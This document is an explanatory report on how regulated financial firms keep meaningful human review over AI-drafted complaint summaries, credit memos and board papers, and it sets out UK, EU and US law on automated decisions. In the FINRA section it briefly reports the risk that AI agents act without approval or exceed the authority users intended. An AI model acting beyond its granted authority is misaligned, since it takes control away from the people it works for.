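# Human review of AI outputs in complaint handling, credit memos and board papers

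## What human review of AI output means in a regulated firm

Human review of AI output means that a person examines what an AI tool has produced and can change or reject it before it takes effect. The output can be a summary, a draft, a score or a recommendation. Banks, insurers and other regulated firms now use such tools in work that leads to a decision about a customer, a borrower or the firm itself, and most of them say that the tool prepares the material and a person decides. How accurate that description is depends on what the person sees and how much they can still change by then. The three cases below, invented but ordinary, show where the difficulty lies.

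### A complaint, a business loan and a board paper

A customer complains to her bank about £180 of overdraft fees charged over five months. In the first month, she had phoned to say that she had lost her job. A language model (software that generates text) summarises her letter, the account notes and the call transcripts in half a page. A second tool classifies the complaint by product and cause, and may flag the customer as vulnerable (in UK regulation, someone whose circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm). That label determines which team gets the case. A complaint handler reads the summary, looks at the account and upholds or rejects the complaint, and the model drafts the bank's reply. The handler's decision is the final judgment, the one that binds the firm.

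Parts of this are already in use. According to Linklaters' *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service*, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, has cited as good practice a tool that searches call recordings for signs of vulnerability. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, one firm in a later set of FCA examples used AI to refine its replies to complaints and tested the new wording on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer. The test did not check whether the replies reached the right answer. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between UK customers and firms, is also adopting AI to help its staff "get to the heart of a case faster, whilst decisions remain human".

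A joinery company asks the same bank for a £400,000 loan to buy machinery. A relationship manager, the banker who looks after the client, collects three years of accounts, the bank statements and a valuation of the workshop that would secure the loan. An AI tool extracts the figures from the accounts, calculates the usual ratios and drafts the credit memo, the document that sets out the borrower's finances, the risks and a recommendation. A credit analyst checks the memo. A credit officer or a committee then approves the loan, changes its terms or turns it down.

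In *Banks are using AI to review loans* (Lugo, 2026), an adviser at the accounting firm Baker Tilly described similar work by tools that refresh a borrower's credit score, update the value of collateral, check whether the property is up for sale and match terms across loan documents. He was talking about how banks set money aside for bad loans, but the tasks are much the same in new lending. A multilateral development bank was exploring a tool that would go further by finding the right credit documents, reading them and drawing conclusions, according to McKinsey's *Banking on gen AI in the credit business*. Drawing conclusions moves a tool from summarising towards recommending.

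The board paper concerns an insurer's proposal to move claims handling to an outside supplier. The operations director's team has a 90-page due-diligence report on the supplier. An AI tool condenses it to two pages, sets out the options and drafts a recommendation. The team edits the draft, and the director signs it off as the paper's sponsor. The final judgment on the paper is the decision to put it before the board. The board then makes its own decision on the proposal, relying on the paper, and few board members are likely to open its sources.

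### Preparing, reviewing, approving and being accountable

Four activities run through all three cases, and job titles tend to blur them.

| | Complaint | Business loan | Board paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing | AI tools, complaint handler | AI tool, relationship manager | AI tool, the director's team |
| Reviewing | Complaint handler | Credit analyst | A team member who knows the due-diligence report |
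| Approving | Complaint handler, or a team leader for larger sums | Credit officer or committee | Operations director |
| Being accountable | Executive responsible for complaints | Executive responsible for lending | Executive responsible for operations |

Preparing means gathering the material and putting it into the form someone will act on. The reviewer checks the AI output against the underlying call, accounts or due-diligence report. Someone who reads a summary, finds it sensible and passes it on has not reviewed it in this sense. The approver has the authority to make the final judgment, and the accountable executive answers to the regulator for the process, even if they never see a case.

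One person can hold several of these roles. The complaint handler in the example prepares, reviews and approves, so nobody else can catch a bad summary before it affects the customer. The operations director both approves the paper and answers for the function it concerns. The roles are most clearly separated for the loan, though the committee may wrongly assume that the analyst has gone back to the accounts. A review point enforces the roles by stopping a case in the workflow until a named person has acted.

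The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice, applies to tools that staff use to support their decisions, including those that a supplier provides or that are built into another system, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). Firms sometimes treat a summarising tool as office software and use the word "AI" only for systems that score or decide, a distinction the FCA does not make. The FCA's examples create no new rules, but they make it hard to argue that a tool used to summarise complaints falls outside the firm's oversight.

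The division of work between people and AI is also changing. The Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance commissioned by the FCA's board, describes an "autonomy spectrum" of five human roles, summarised in TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*. An operator uses AI as a tool, a collaborator plans and acts with it, and at the consultant stage the AI compares options and makes recommendations. Further along, people set boundaries and oversee outcomes. A firm can move some way along this spectrum without changing any job descriptions.

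### How an early step can settle the outcome

Suppose the half-page summary of the complaint gives the amount, the dates and the request for a refund but leaves out the phone call about the lost job. The classifier works from the summary, so it files the case under fees and charges and does not flag the customer as vulnerable. The case goes to the general queue, where a handler compares the fees with the bank's tariff, finds that they match and rejects the complaint. He had the power to decide otherwise and might well have used it, but nothing in front of him gave him a reason to. He checked only that the bank had charged the right amount, when the customer had asked whether it should have charged her at all, given what she had told it.

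The credit memo and the board paper can go wrong in the same way. A note to the joinery company's accounts discloses that one housebuilder provides 60% of its sales, under a contract that ends in the spring. If the draft memo includes turnover and profit but omits the note, an analyst who checks the memo's figures against the accounts will find them all correct, and the committee will discuss a borrower that looks safer than it is. The insurer's due-diligence report may recommend the supplier only on condition that the supplier first replaces its claims system. If the two-page version omits that condition, the board approves something the report did not recommend.

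Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch than wrong numbers because there is nothing on the page to query. To find a missing fact, the reviewer has to go back to the source or know the type of case well enough to notice what is absent. The same risk arises at intake, where the FCA warns against relying too heavily on language models to identify signs of vulnerability without testing and safeguards, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). Fluent text makes omissions harder still to notice. *It's Still Not Magic* (2026), published by the IFoA, the actuaries' professional body, says AI outputs "can be useful, confident, and wrong at the same time".

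Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can affect a conscientious reviewer, particularly one who has seen the tool get two hundred summaries right in a row. Rubber-stamping is approving an AI output without weighing it, often because the workload leaves no time to do so. The complaint handler checked the fees, so he did not rubber-stamp the output, but he showed some automation bias because he never opened the call transcript. A firm that looks only for rubber-stamping, for example by flagging approvals made within seconds, would have passed his work as sound.

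### Four timings of review

Firms also differ in when a person reviews the output. Under the strictest arrangement, someone examines every complaint letter, credit memo or board paper before it goes out or takes effect. This is the only timing under which every case gets human review as defined above. It is also the most expensive, and its cost rises with volume, so a firm that adopted AI to save time will feel pressure to shorten the reviews.

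When a firm reviews only flagged cases, a person sees those that meet a set condition and the rest go through. Morgan (2025), in *How banks can avoid the dangers of AI slop*, suggests that a bank could process credit card applications automatically but have a person step in at certain thresholds of affordability or default risk. Morgan works for a software vendor, though the practice he describes is long established in card lending. In the Bank of England's survey of UK firms, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 55% of AI use cases involved some automated decision-making, and 24% of those kept human oversight for critical or ambiguous decisions. This kind of review depends on flagging the right cases. Loan size is a safe trigger because the bank knows it for certain. A vulnerability marker produced by an AI tool is weaker, because if the tool fails to mark a vulnerable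 customer, she may be harmed and the reviewer may never see her case.

Sampling afterwards means that people examine a share of cases once the decisions have gone out. Morgan also mentions it as a check on the algorithm's performance. It is useful for that but does little for the individual. Suppose a firm sends 10,000 complaint letters a month, and 1% of them, or 100, contain a material error. If reviewers sample 5% of the letters, they can expect to see about five of those 100. Even if their catch rate (the share of material errors that reviewers find and correct) is perfect within the sample, about 95 customers keep the wrong answer unless the firm uses what it has learned to look for them.

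Review is weakest when it happens only after a customer objects, because it relies on the customer knowing that something went wrong, and a clear, courteous letter may persuade her that nothing did. The ombudsman currently receives very few complaints about firms' use of AI, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow. This could mean that firms use AI well, but it could equally mean that customers cannot tell when a tool has influenced their case. For a loan the bank should not have made, or a board paper with a missing condition, there may be nobody in a position to object until the loss occurs.

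A firm can combine these timings within one process, and descriptions of such a process tend to be misleading. A bank can truthfully say "a person reviews every complaint" if handlers check every final letter, even if nobody checks the AI's summaries or routing. The firm has to settle the timing of review separately for each AI output.

### How far these uses have spread

The best UK figures come from the fourth survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, published on 26 October 2026. Of 196 firms, 86% reported using AI, compared with 75% in 2024, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed in between, however. Of the 105 firms that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents (systems that can carry out several steps of a task by themselves), mostly to support decisions that people made and executed, and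 2% reported agents with broad autonomy.

Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that most respondents had at least one AI system in production. Generative AI, which writes summaries and drafts, made up 56% of reported systems. Fewer than 10% of respondents expected AI agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. Ten respondents accounted for 43% of all reported systems.

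The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) found that 55% of surveyed EU banks already used general-purpose or agentic AI in consumer-facing processes, with fraud detection among the most common uses. EU securities firms, by contrast, reported mostly internal uses. These made up 87% of reported uses in a survey by ESMA, the EU markets authority, according to Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal*. The survey was voluntary, and ESMA did not claim that it was representative.

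There is less evidence on the three processes themselves. Complaint handling is among the uses in the FCA's AI Live Testing, a scheme in which firms try out systems in a controlled live setting. NatWest, Monzo and Santander were in the first cohort, according to MPA's *FCA streamlines complaints reporting for firms*. This is evidence of serious trials, but not of how many firms use AI for complaints. In McKinsey's survey of 44 institutions in the second half of 2024, drafting credit memos was among the most piloted uses in credit. 27% of institutions were piloting tools that synthesise information for credit decisions, and none had fully deployed one. Those numbers are two years old and probably understate present use. None of these figures covers board papers separately. The closest category is McKinsey's "ad hoc" assistants for document processing and quick questions, which 24% of institutions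 had fully deployed. Such a tool can condense a due-diligence report without anyone registering it as a board-paper system.

Vendors' surveys give more dramatic figures. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that 299 of 300 banks used AI in credit and risk decisions, according to research by FT Longitude with the software companies SAS and Microsoft. That count includes older predictive models, and "using AI in decisions" could cover a tool that fetches a credit score, so the figure is weak evidence of how many banks let a tool decide.

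All these surveys record what firms say about their own arrangements. A firm that says humans make its decisions may employ a handler who opens the call transcript, or one who clears forty letters an hour. Covington's *UK financial services regulators approach to artificial intelligence in 2026* (2026) reports that firms have asked regulators how a "human-in-the-loop" can be meaningful as AI makes more of the decisions.

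Anyone setting up such a review, or checking whether an existing one is real, therefore needs to know three things. The first is which named person can change the outcome and what they see before deciding. The second is what keeps the review in place when volumes rise or a supplier alters the tool. This is a practical concern because third-party systems made up 53% of those that UK firms rated highly material. The third is what proves that the review happened when a customer, an auditor or the ombudsman asks about one case a year later.

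## When the law requires a person to decide, and what counts as deciding

No general rule in UK, EU or US law requires a person to make every decision that involves AI. UK and EU data protection law has special rules for when a machine alone makes a serious decision about an individual. The EU's AI Act adds duties for certain kinds of system, even when a person makes the final decision. US firms work mostly under older rules on lending and supervision. A firm has to establish which of these rules apply to its process before asking whether its reviewer does enough.

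### The choice UK law gives a firm

Until 5 February 2026, Article 22 of the UK GDPR (the version of the EU's data protection regulation that the UK kept after Brexit) prohibited solely automated decisions with serious effects on a person, apart from narrow exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it from that date with Articles 22A to 22D, which do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the new rules as more permissive and led by safeguards.

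Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if no person has a meaningful part in taking it, and significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person it concerns. Article 22B restricts some uses, Article 22C sets out the safeguards, and Article 22D allows ministers to make further regulations, including on which cases count as having meaningful human involvement.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, published draft guidance on these articles in March 2026. Its chapter on scope, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), limits the rules on automated decision-making (ADM) to cases where a system makes a significant decision about a person with no meaningful human involvement. A system makes a decision of its own if it weighs up someone's rental history and refuses them a flat, but not if it merely applies a rule set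 by a human, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards.

The ICO gives automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant decision, and freezing a bank account can be another. The same decision may be trivial for most people but serious for someone already in difficulty. The ICO expects a firm to apply the safeguards to everyone unless it can confidently tell the two groups apart.

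A firm can therefore put meaningful human involvement into every significant decision, which takes those decisions outside Articles 22A to 22D, though the rest of data protection law still applies. Or it can let the system decide and give customers the Article 22C safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention on request and a way to contest the result.

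However, a firm may base a solely automated decision on special category data, such as health information, only with the person's explicit consent, or where a contract or the law provides the basis for the decision and a substantial public interest condition also applies. This affects complaint handling because a note that a customer is vulnerable often records an illness. A firm also cannot justify a solely automated decision by relying on "recognised legitimate interest", a set of pre-approved public-interest purposes. It can rely on ordinary legitimate interests, though Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) points out that EU law does not allow this.

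A firm is most exposed when it wrongly believes it has human involvement, because the law treats its decisions as solely automated and it has probably built none of the safeguards. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The group was small and the findings do not concern lending or complaints, but the same misunderstanding could easily arise there. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

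### What the ICO counts as meaningful involvement

Article 22A does not define "meaningful", but it requires firms to consider how far a decision relies on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour). The ICO's draft lists criteria for what counts as meaningful and describes the list as non-exhaustive.

The reviewer must be able to influence the outcome, which depends largely on timing. The reviewer has to be involved before the firm applies the decision to the person. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system decides in real time whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and nobody looks at a case unless the customer challenges the result. The ICO finds no meaningful human involvement in this process. It also doesn't count the work of the people who designed the system, since they finished long before the system assessed any particular customer,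 or of staff who only type in the data.

Influence also requires authority, and the ICO wants the reviewer to have discretion to alter the decision. Job descriptions are a poor guide to whether the reviewer has it. Suppose a complaint handler can accept an AI recommendation with one click but needs a team leader's consent to depart from it. She can influence the outcome, but she has less authority to change it than to approve it. The draft does not discuss this arrangement. A firm that uses it would have to show that handlers ask for consent and team leaders give it.

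The next criterion is training, so that the reviewer understands the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Someone who checks summaries of phone calls probably benefits most from knowing what the tool tends to leave out.

The reviewer should also take into account the relevant data and factors "on which the decision was based". This wording fits a credit score, where the inputs are known, better than it fits a summary. In the overdraft complaint, the handler arguably considered everything the decision was based on, because the summary had already left out the call about the lost job. A strict regulator might answer that the call was relevant data and that he should have looked for it. The draft leaves this unclear, so a firm would be wise to require access to the source material, whatever the final wording.

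Reviewers should apply these criteria every time they make a decision about a person, so the ICO rejects ad hoc spot checks as human involvement. If a tool decides complaints and staff check 5% of the letters before they go out, the decisions in the other 95% are still solely automated.

The ICO does not specify how much thought a reviewer must give each case, only that their involvement must be active and more than a token gesture. In its example, an HR manager issues a warning for lateness after reviewing data from an automated clocking-in system, and the ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. It does not say how long the manager spent or whether she asked the employee for an explanation. The criteria mostly concern the reviewer's position and opportunity, so a reviewer could meet them and still miss a serious error.

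In ICO guidance, "must" marks a legal requirement and "should" marks what the regulator expects a firm to do to comply effectively. The draft uses "must" for the rule on timing and "should" for the list of criteria and the advice to keep a record of how the human took part. A firm could in principle defend a different approach to the "should" items, but it would need a good reason.

### Human involvement and human intervention

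The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) warns firms not to confuse human involvement with human intervention. Both terms describe a person who can change the result, but at different stages.

| | Human involvement | Human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Before the decision takes effect | After a solely automated decision |
| What starts it | The firm's process, in every case | A request from the person affected |
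| What the reviewer considers | The relevant data and factors behind the decision | The data the system used, plus anything the person adds |
| Effect in law | Takes the decision outside Articles 22A to 22D | Provides one of the safeguards in Article 22C |

Human review on appeal therefore does not count as human involvement in the original decision. If a lender's system refuses applications and a person reconsiders them on request, the lender may be acting lawfully, but it cannot claim that a person made the original decisions.

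Customers also need more than a telephone number on a refusal letter to decide whether to ask for human intervention, so the ICO expects firms to explain the individual decision. For a loan, the explanation might cover the data used, the period it came from and the risk factors the system identified. The reviewer needs all the relevant original facts and must consider new evidence from the customer. The firm must act without undue delay and within one month at the latest, with up to two more months if the case is complex or the person has made several requests.

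Firms should also monitor how often reviewers change decisions that customers challenge. If this happens regularly, the system may be at fault, and other customers may have received the same wrong answer without complaining. Spot checks don't count as intervention either, because the customer must start it.

### How settled the UK position is

The ICO closed its consultation on the draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 29 May 2026. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, lawyers expected a final version that summer. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an ICO report on online advertising dated 13 November, still lists "forthcoming AI and ADM guidance products" among the regulator's next steps, so the final version had apparently not appeared by then. The ICO explains in the draft's introduction that its previous guidance remains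 available in the meantime. That guidance predates the 2025 Act, so the draft better indicates how the regulator reads the new articles.

Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the regulator to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which Mondaq does not expect to take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account where it is relevant, which gives it more weight than guidance. The regulator is now the Information Commission, which took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). It still publishes under the initials ICO.

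AI agents are likely to produce the next set of disputes. In October 2026 the regulator opened a call for evidence on them, summarised in Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). The regulator expects firms to assess the whole workflow, because several small machine decisions can add up to a significant one. Human involvement at one point in the workflow is not necessarily meaningful. Guidance drawing on the responses should appear in spring 2027, according to Malcolm's *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers reminded to meet their data* (2026).

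### The EU prohibition and the SCHUFA judgment

The EU has kept the stricter model. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the firm must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Even if a UK lender and an EU lender ran the same automated process with much the same appeals team, the EU lender would still need one of these exceptions.

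In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU's Court of Justice considered who takes the decision when one organisation produces a score and another acts on it. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit reference agency. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and delete entries that were allegedly wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but treated the weighting as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders took the decisions.

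The Court disagreed. It held that automatically scoring a person's ability to pay is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract with that person. It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court also reasoned that treating the score only as preparation would leave a gap in protection. The agency, which could explain the score, would not have to do so under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender responsible for the decision usually could not explain it.

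Summaries often go beyond what the Court held in SCHUFA. Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*, for instance, attributes a test to the Court based on whether the person can actually obtain human help, but the ruling depends on how strongly the recipient of the score relies on it. The Court did not hold that every credit score is an automated decision, and it did not say what share of lenders' decisions must follow the score before the lenders count as drawing on it "strongly". It also left the German court to decide whether national law authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

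The Court also did not consider a tool that drafts recommendations for a bank's own staff. Its reasoning could still apply, since a recommendation that staff almost always follow may in effect decide the matter before they see it. But if analysts accept 98% of an AI tool's recommendations, the tool may be very good or the analysts may have stopped checking. A low override rate (the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject) doesn't show which, so a bank that wants to rely on its analysts needs evidence of what they weighed.

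On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 on Uber, Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* reports. Between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, permanently if the low ratings persisted. The case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority accepted that Uber could have people review these decisions, Mondaq reports, but said that the review had to be effective and able to change the outcome, and that Uber's was not. Uber has since changed the practice and has appealed the fine.

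### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems, including their human oversight, according to risk, and a system can be high-risk even if a person takes every decision. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. A listed system is not high-risk if it does not materially influence a decision, for example because it performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but this exception does not apply to systems that profile individuals. A tool that only copies figures from a consumer's payslips might qualify for the exception, but one that assesses the consumer as a borrower would not.

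Article 14 concerns the system's provider, usually the company that developed it. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias (which the Act names), interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 14 does not require a person to approve each credit decision, so a lender could comply with it and still break Article 22 of the GDPR.

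Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A bank that buys a credit-scoring tool must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. A bank that builds its own tool has the duties of both provider and deployer.

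This division leaves a gap, which Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier examine in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). The provider has to enable awareness of automation bias, but the way the deployer sets up the work also contributes to the bias. A vendor that puts a warning on the screen still cannot control how many cases the bank gives each analyst, or whether the bank rewards speed. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with such causes, and they question whether the law should require only awareness when the risk is the bias itself. They suggest that the technical standards supporting the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI. Until the standards do this, a regulator will find it easier to check that a bank trained its analysts than to show that the analysts still defer too readily to the tool.

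None of the EU AI Act's duties on high-risk credit scoring applies yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies during the delay, so a lender that drops human review because of the postponement is making a mistake.

### The United States

No federal statute gives Americans a general right to have a person make a decision instead of a machine, or reconsider one a machine has made. A rejected borrower can get the reasons for the refusal and dispute errors in a credit report, but neither right guarantees that a person will decide the application. Supervisors' guidance on model risk covers how banks control their models and gives customers no right to human review.

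For brokerage firms, the closest thing to an official view on human approval is the *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025 by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises them. The report lists AI agents that act without human validation and approval among the emerging risks. FINRA also warns that agents may exceed the authority the user meant to give them, and that their many steps may be hard to trace afterwards. It suggests that firms consider where to place a "human in the loop", how to track what agents do and how to restrict their actions. The report creates no new obligations, but FINRA's existing rules on supervision apply to work done with AI as they do to any other work.

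California has gone further and defined human involvement. State regulators approved rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025, and businesses that already use it for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

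The California wording deals with the missing phone call better than the ICO's draft because it extends to relevant information outside the AI output. A handler who worked only from the summary would struggle to meet that standard. The wording has limited reach in finance, however, because California's privacy statute exempts personal information that the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act already covers, including much of what banks hold about retail customers. The rules are therefore more likely to affect a bank's employment decisions than its lending decisions.

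### The complaint, the loan and the board paper

Of the three cases, the overdraft complaint comes closest to falling under the UK rules. It concerns an individual, and £180 may matter a lot to someone who has just lost her job, so the bank should assume that a rejection could be significant. The handler had authority, acted before the letter went out and compared the fees with the tariff. Under most of the ICO's criteria, the handler's involvement was meaningful, even though the result was bad. The customer's best argument is probably under the complaint-handling rules, which require a fair investigation.

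The bank should look more closely at the steps before a complaint reaches the handler. If the classifier files a letter as general feedback and nobody opens it, the system may have disposed of a complaint with no human involvement. The EU AI Act's high-risk list does not include complaint handling, but it does include emotion recognition. A tool that infers distress from a caller's voice could therefore be high-risk, while one that searches the transcript for the words "lost my job" is not.

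The £400,000 loan mostly falls outside these rules because the borrower is a company. A company has no rights under Article 22 of the GDPR or its UK successors, and the AI Act's entry on creditworthiness covers only natural persons. The details of the application can change this. If the joinery's owner gives a personal guarantee and the bank's tool scores her own credit history, the bank is processing her personal data, and an automated refusal that depends on her score may affect her significantly. If she trades in her own name without a company, the applicant is an individual. A bank that sorts its tools into "retail" and "business" will overlook both situations.

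The board paper concerns moving claims handling to a supplier, which is a decision about the insurer's operations. Neither Article 22 nor the AI Act's high-risk rules require anyone to check the AI's two-page summary. The insurer's reasons for review must come from its own policy on board papers, the rules on outsourcing, and the general duties of its directors, who in the UK must exercise reasonable care, skill and diligence. Those duties do not set out criteria for a reviewer, so the insurer has to write its own. It could reasonably borrow the ICO's list and add a requirement that someone read the due-diligence report.

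## Choosing who holds final judgment

The law leaves firms to decide most of who holds final judgment. The ICO's criteria describe what a reviewer must be able to do, but not which employee should review or who answers for the result. A firm can list the decisions in the process, rate each by how much harm a mistake would do and how easily someone could reverse it, choose when a person reviews it, and then name the people responsible. A firm that names people first will probably pick whoever did the job before it adopted the tool, and may leave nobody in charge of the steps the tool now performs.

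### Listing the decisions and rating them

Before the handler opens the overdraft complaint to decide whether to uphold it, the bank's tools have already made several other decisions. They have classified the letter as a complaint, identified its subject, selected the facts for the summary, assessed whether the customer may be vulnerable and chosen the team to deal with her. A firm can find such decisions by following a real case from start to finish and asking at each step whether a different result would have changed what the next person saw, or who that person was. Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026), in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, recommend a similar exercise for the whole firm, mapping its "autonomy footprint" and prioritising oversight.

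Managers make some of the decisions long before a case arrives. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, studied German consumer loans of up to about €1 million through a round table with 13 experts and interviews with 19, ten of whom worked for lenders. Managers at these lenders set the rules for recommending or refusing a loan, and IT staff build them into the system. One banking expert complained that online application forms had no free-text field, so customers with unusual circumstances could not describe them. The list should therefore include thresholds, standard prompts, templates and form fields.

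*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) is a sensible starting point for the rating, though its recommendations to the FCA's board are not rules. Mills expects retail financial firms to automate more of the work that is routine and easy to reverse, and to apply stronger controls to actions that are high in value or material to a customer's outcome.

A decision is reversible only if the firm can undo it and someone notices the mistake in time. The bank can refund £180 at any point, but a customer who accepts a polite rejection won't ask for it, and she may miss a rent payment. Once the joinery company has spent its £400,000 on machinery, the bank cannot recover the money by changing its mind. If the bank refuses the loan, it can reconsider more easily, although another buyer may have bought the machines by then. The insurer can drop its outsourcing plan until it signs the contract. After its claims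 staff have left, going back would be slow and expensive.

Early steps need different treatment because almost any of them looks harmless alone. Sending a complaint to the wrong queue does no harm if the next handler spots the mistake. If nobody is likely to, the firm should give the routing step the same rating as the wrongful rejection it could lead to.

The ratings largely determine the timing. Where a mistake would do serious harm and be hard to reverse, a person should decide every case before the outcome takes effect. Where the harm would be small and easy to put right, the firm can automate the step and check a sample of the results. For steps between these extremes, it can send people the cases that meet a set condition, if it can identify those cases reliably. Mills expects people to continue to approve, review or take over some work, including complex complaint investigations and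 disputed transactions.

The German lenders use a traffic light for this. Green means the front-desk adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means the adviser should reject it. Yellow means the system has no clear recommendation, and the adviser must pass the application to a risk analyst, who considers further criteria and decides largely independently of the system. Züger and colleagues regard this as good practice for complex decisions. The approach is harder to copy with a language model because the lenders' systems apply fixed rules, which make a borderline score easy to recognise, whereas a summary that omits a phone call may give no sign of uncertainty. For complaints, a bank would do better to decide which cases to refer using facts it already holds, such as wages that have stopped arriving in the customer's account.

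### What each person is there to do

Before the firm chooses who holds final judgment, it should be able to say what purpose that person will serve. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, found that policymakers who want a person involved in automated decisions rarely explain that person's purpose. The paper describes nine possible roles, and one person can have several.

Most firms probably have the corrective role in mind, which covers three kinds of work. A person may correct a factual error, adjust an answer that is technically right but wrong in the circumstances, or counter a bias in the system. The complaint handler in the overdraft case did only the first, when the customer needed the second. An instruction to "check the AI summary" would not have made that clear to him.

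In a resilience role, a person takes over when the system fails. Three other roles serve the customer more directly. Someone in a justificatory role gives reasons for the decision, someone in a dignitary role protects the dignity of the person it affects, and someone in an interface role helps people deal with the system. In a friction role, people slow the process down, as a credit committee that meets only on Thursdays does, whether or not anyone intended it.

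The remaining roles need more caution because, although their aims can be legitimate, none of them requires the person to find a mistake. In an accountability role, a person bears liability or blame. A "stand-in" is there to show that something has been done, or to represent other people and human values. A "warm body" is there to preserve a job. If a manager can explain a reviewer's purpose only by saying that the regulator expects one, the reviewer is a stand-in, and the firm should not count on that person to correct anything.

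Züger and colleagues add a special-case role for someone with the authority and ability to recognise when the system can't handle a case and to deal with it differently. A bank adviser told them about a couple who applied for credit after the man had taken a severance payment, ten months before his pension was due to start. The payment would comfortably cover the gap, but the rating system treated him as having no income. Another interviewee described a home loan to parents on parental leave, which the bank processed manually. In both cases, correcting a figure would not have been enough, because the system had no suitable place to enter the facts.

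The paper also extends the resilience role to the analyst who receives a yellow light. The system passes this analyst a case it cannot settle, even though nothing has broken down.

This discretion can also hurt customers. One adviser described colleagues who turned down a sound business because the bank had once suffered a default in the same sector. A firm that lets people decide special cases should ask for their reasons and compare those reasons across cases, including refusals. The study relied on interviews and did not test whether the exceptions led to better lending, so it is good evidence of how experienced staff use their discretion but much weaker evidence of how often they use it well.

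For the joinery loan, the credit analyst corrects errors and also needs authority to treat the application as a special case. The note about the housebuilder's contract contains no error, but it makes last year's turnover a poor guide to next year's. The credit officer gives reasons for the decision and answers for it within the bank.

### What the approver needs

Mills says that firms must be clear about what a person in the loop should do, what information they receive, when they can intervene, how the firm records their challenge and how escalation works. The person making the final judgment needs all five points to be clear.

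The approver must have authority to refuse a case, and should also be able to send it back, ask for more evidence or change the terms. Someone who can only approve or escalate will tend to approve whatever is tolerable. A credit officer who thinks a £400,000 loan is too large but £250,000 would be safe should be able to offer the smaller loan.

A competent reviewer knows the subject and has a reasonable idea of what the tool can do. A person who understands language models but has never read a set of accounts should not approve business loans. Experienced lenders, however, can misjudge the technology. Züger and colleagues found that staff who worked closely with the credit system called it AI, although managers explained that it followed fixed rules, and that even some experts overestimated its abilities. People who think a system has accounted for everything have less reason to look for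 what it missed.

The approver also needs access to the source material. To check what a customer said on the phone, the approver needs to open the transcript rather than ask the AI tool, because the tool's answer may leave out the same details as the summary. An approver need not read everything if a competent reviewer already has, but must be able to check the points the decision depends on.
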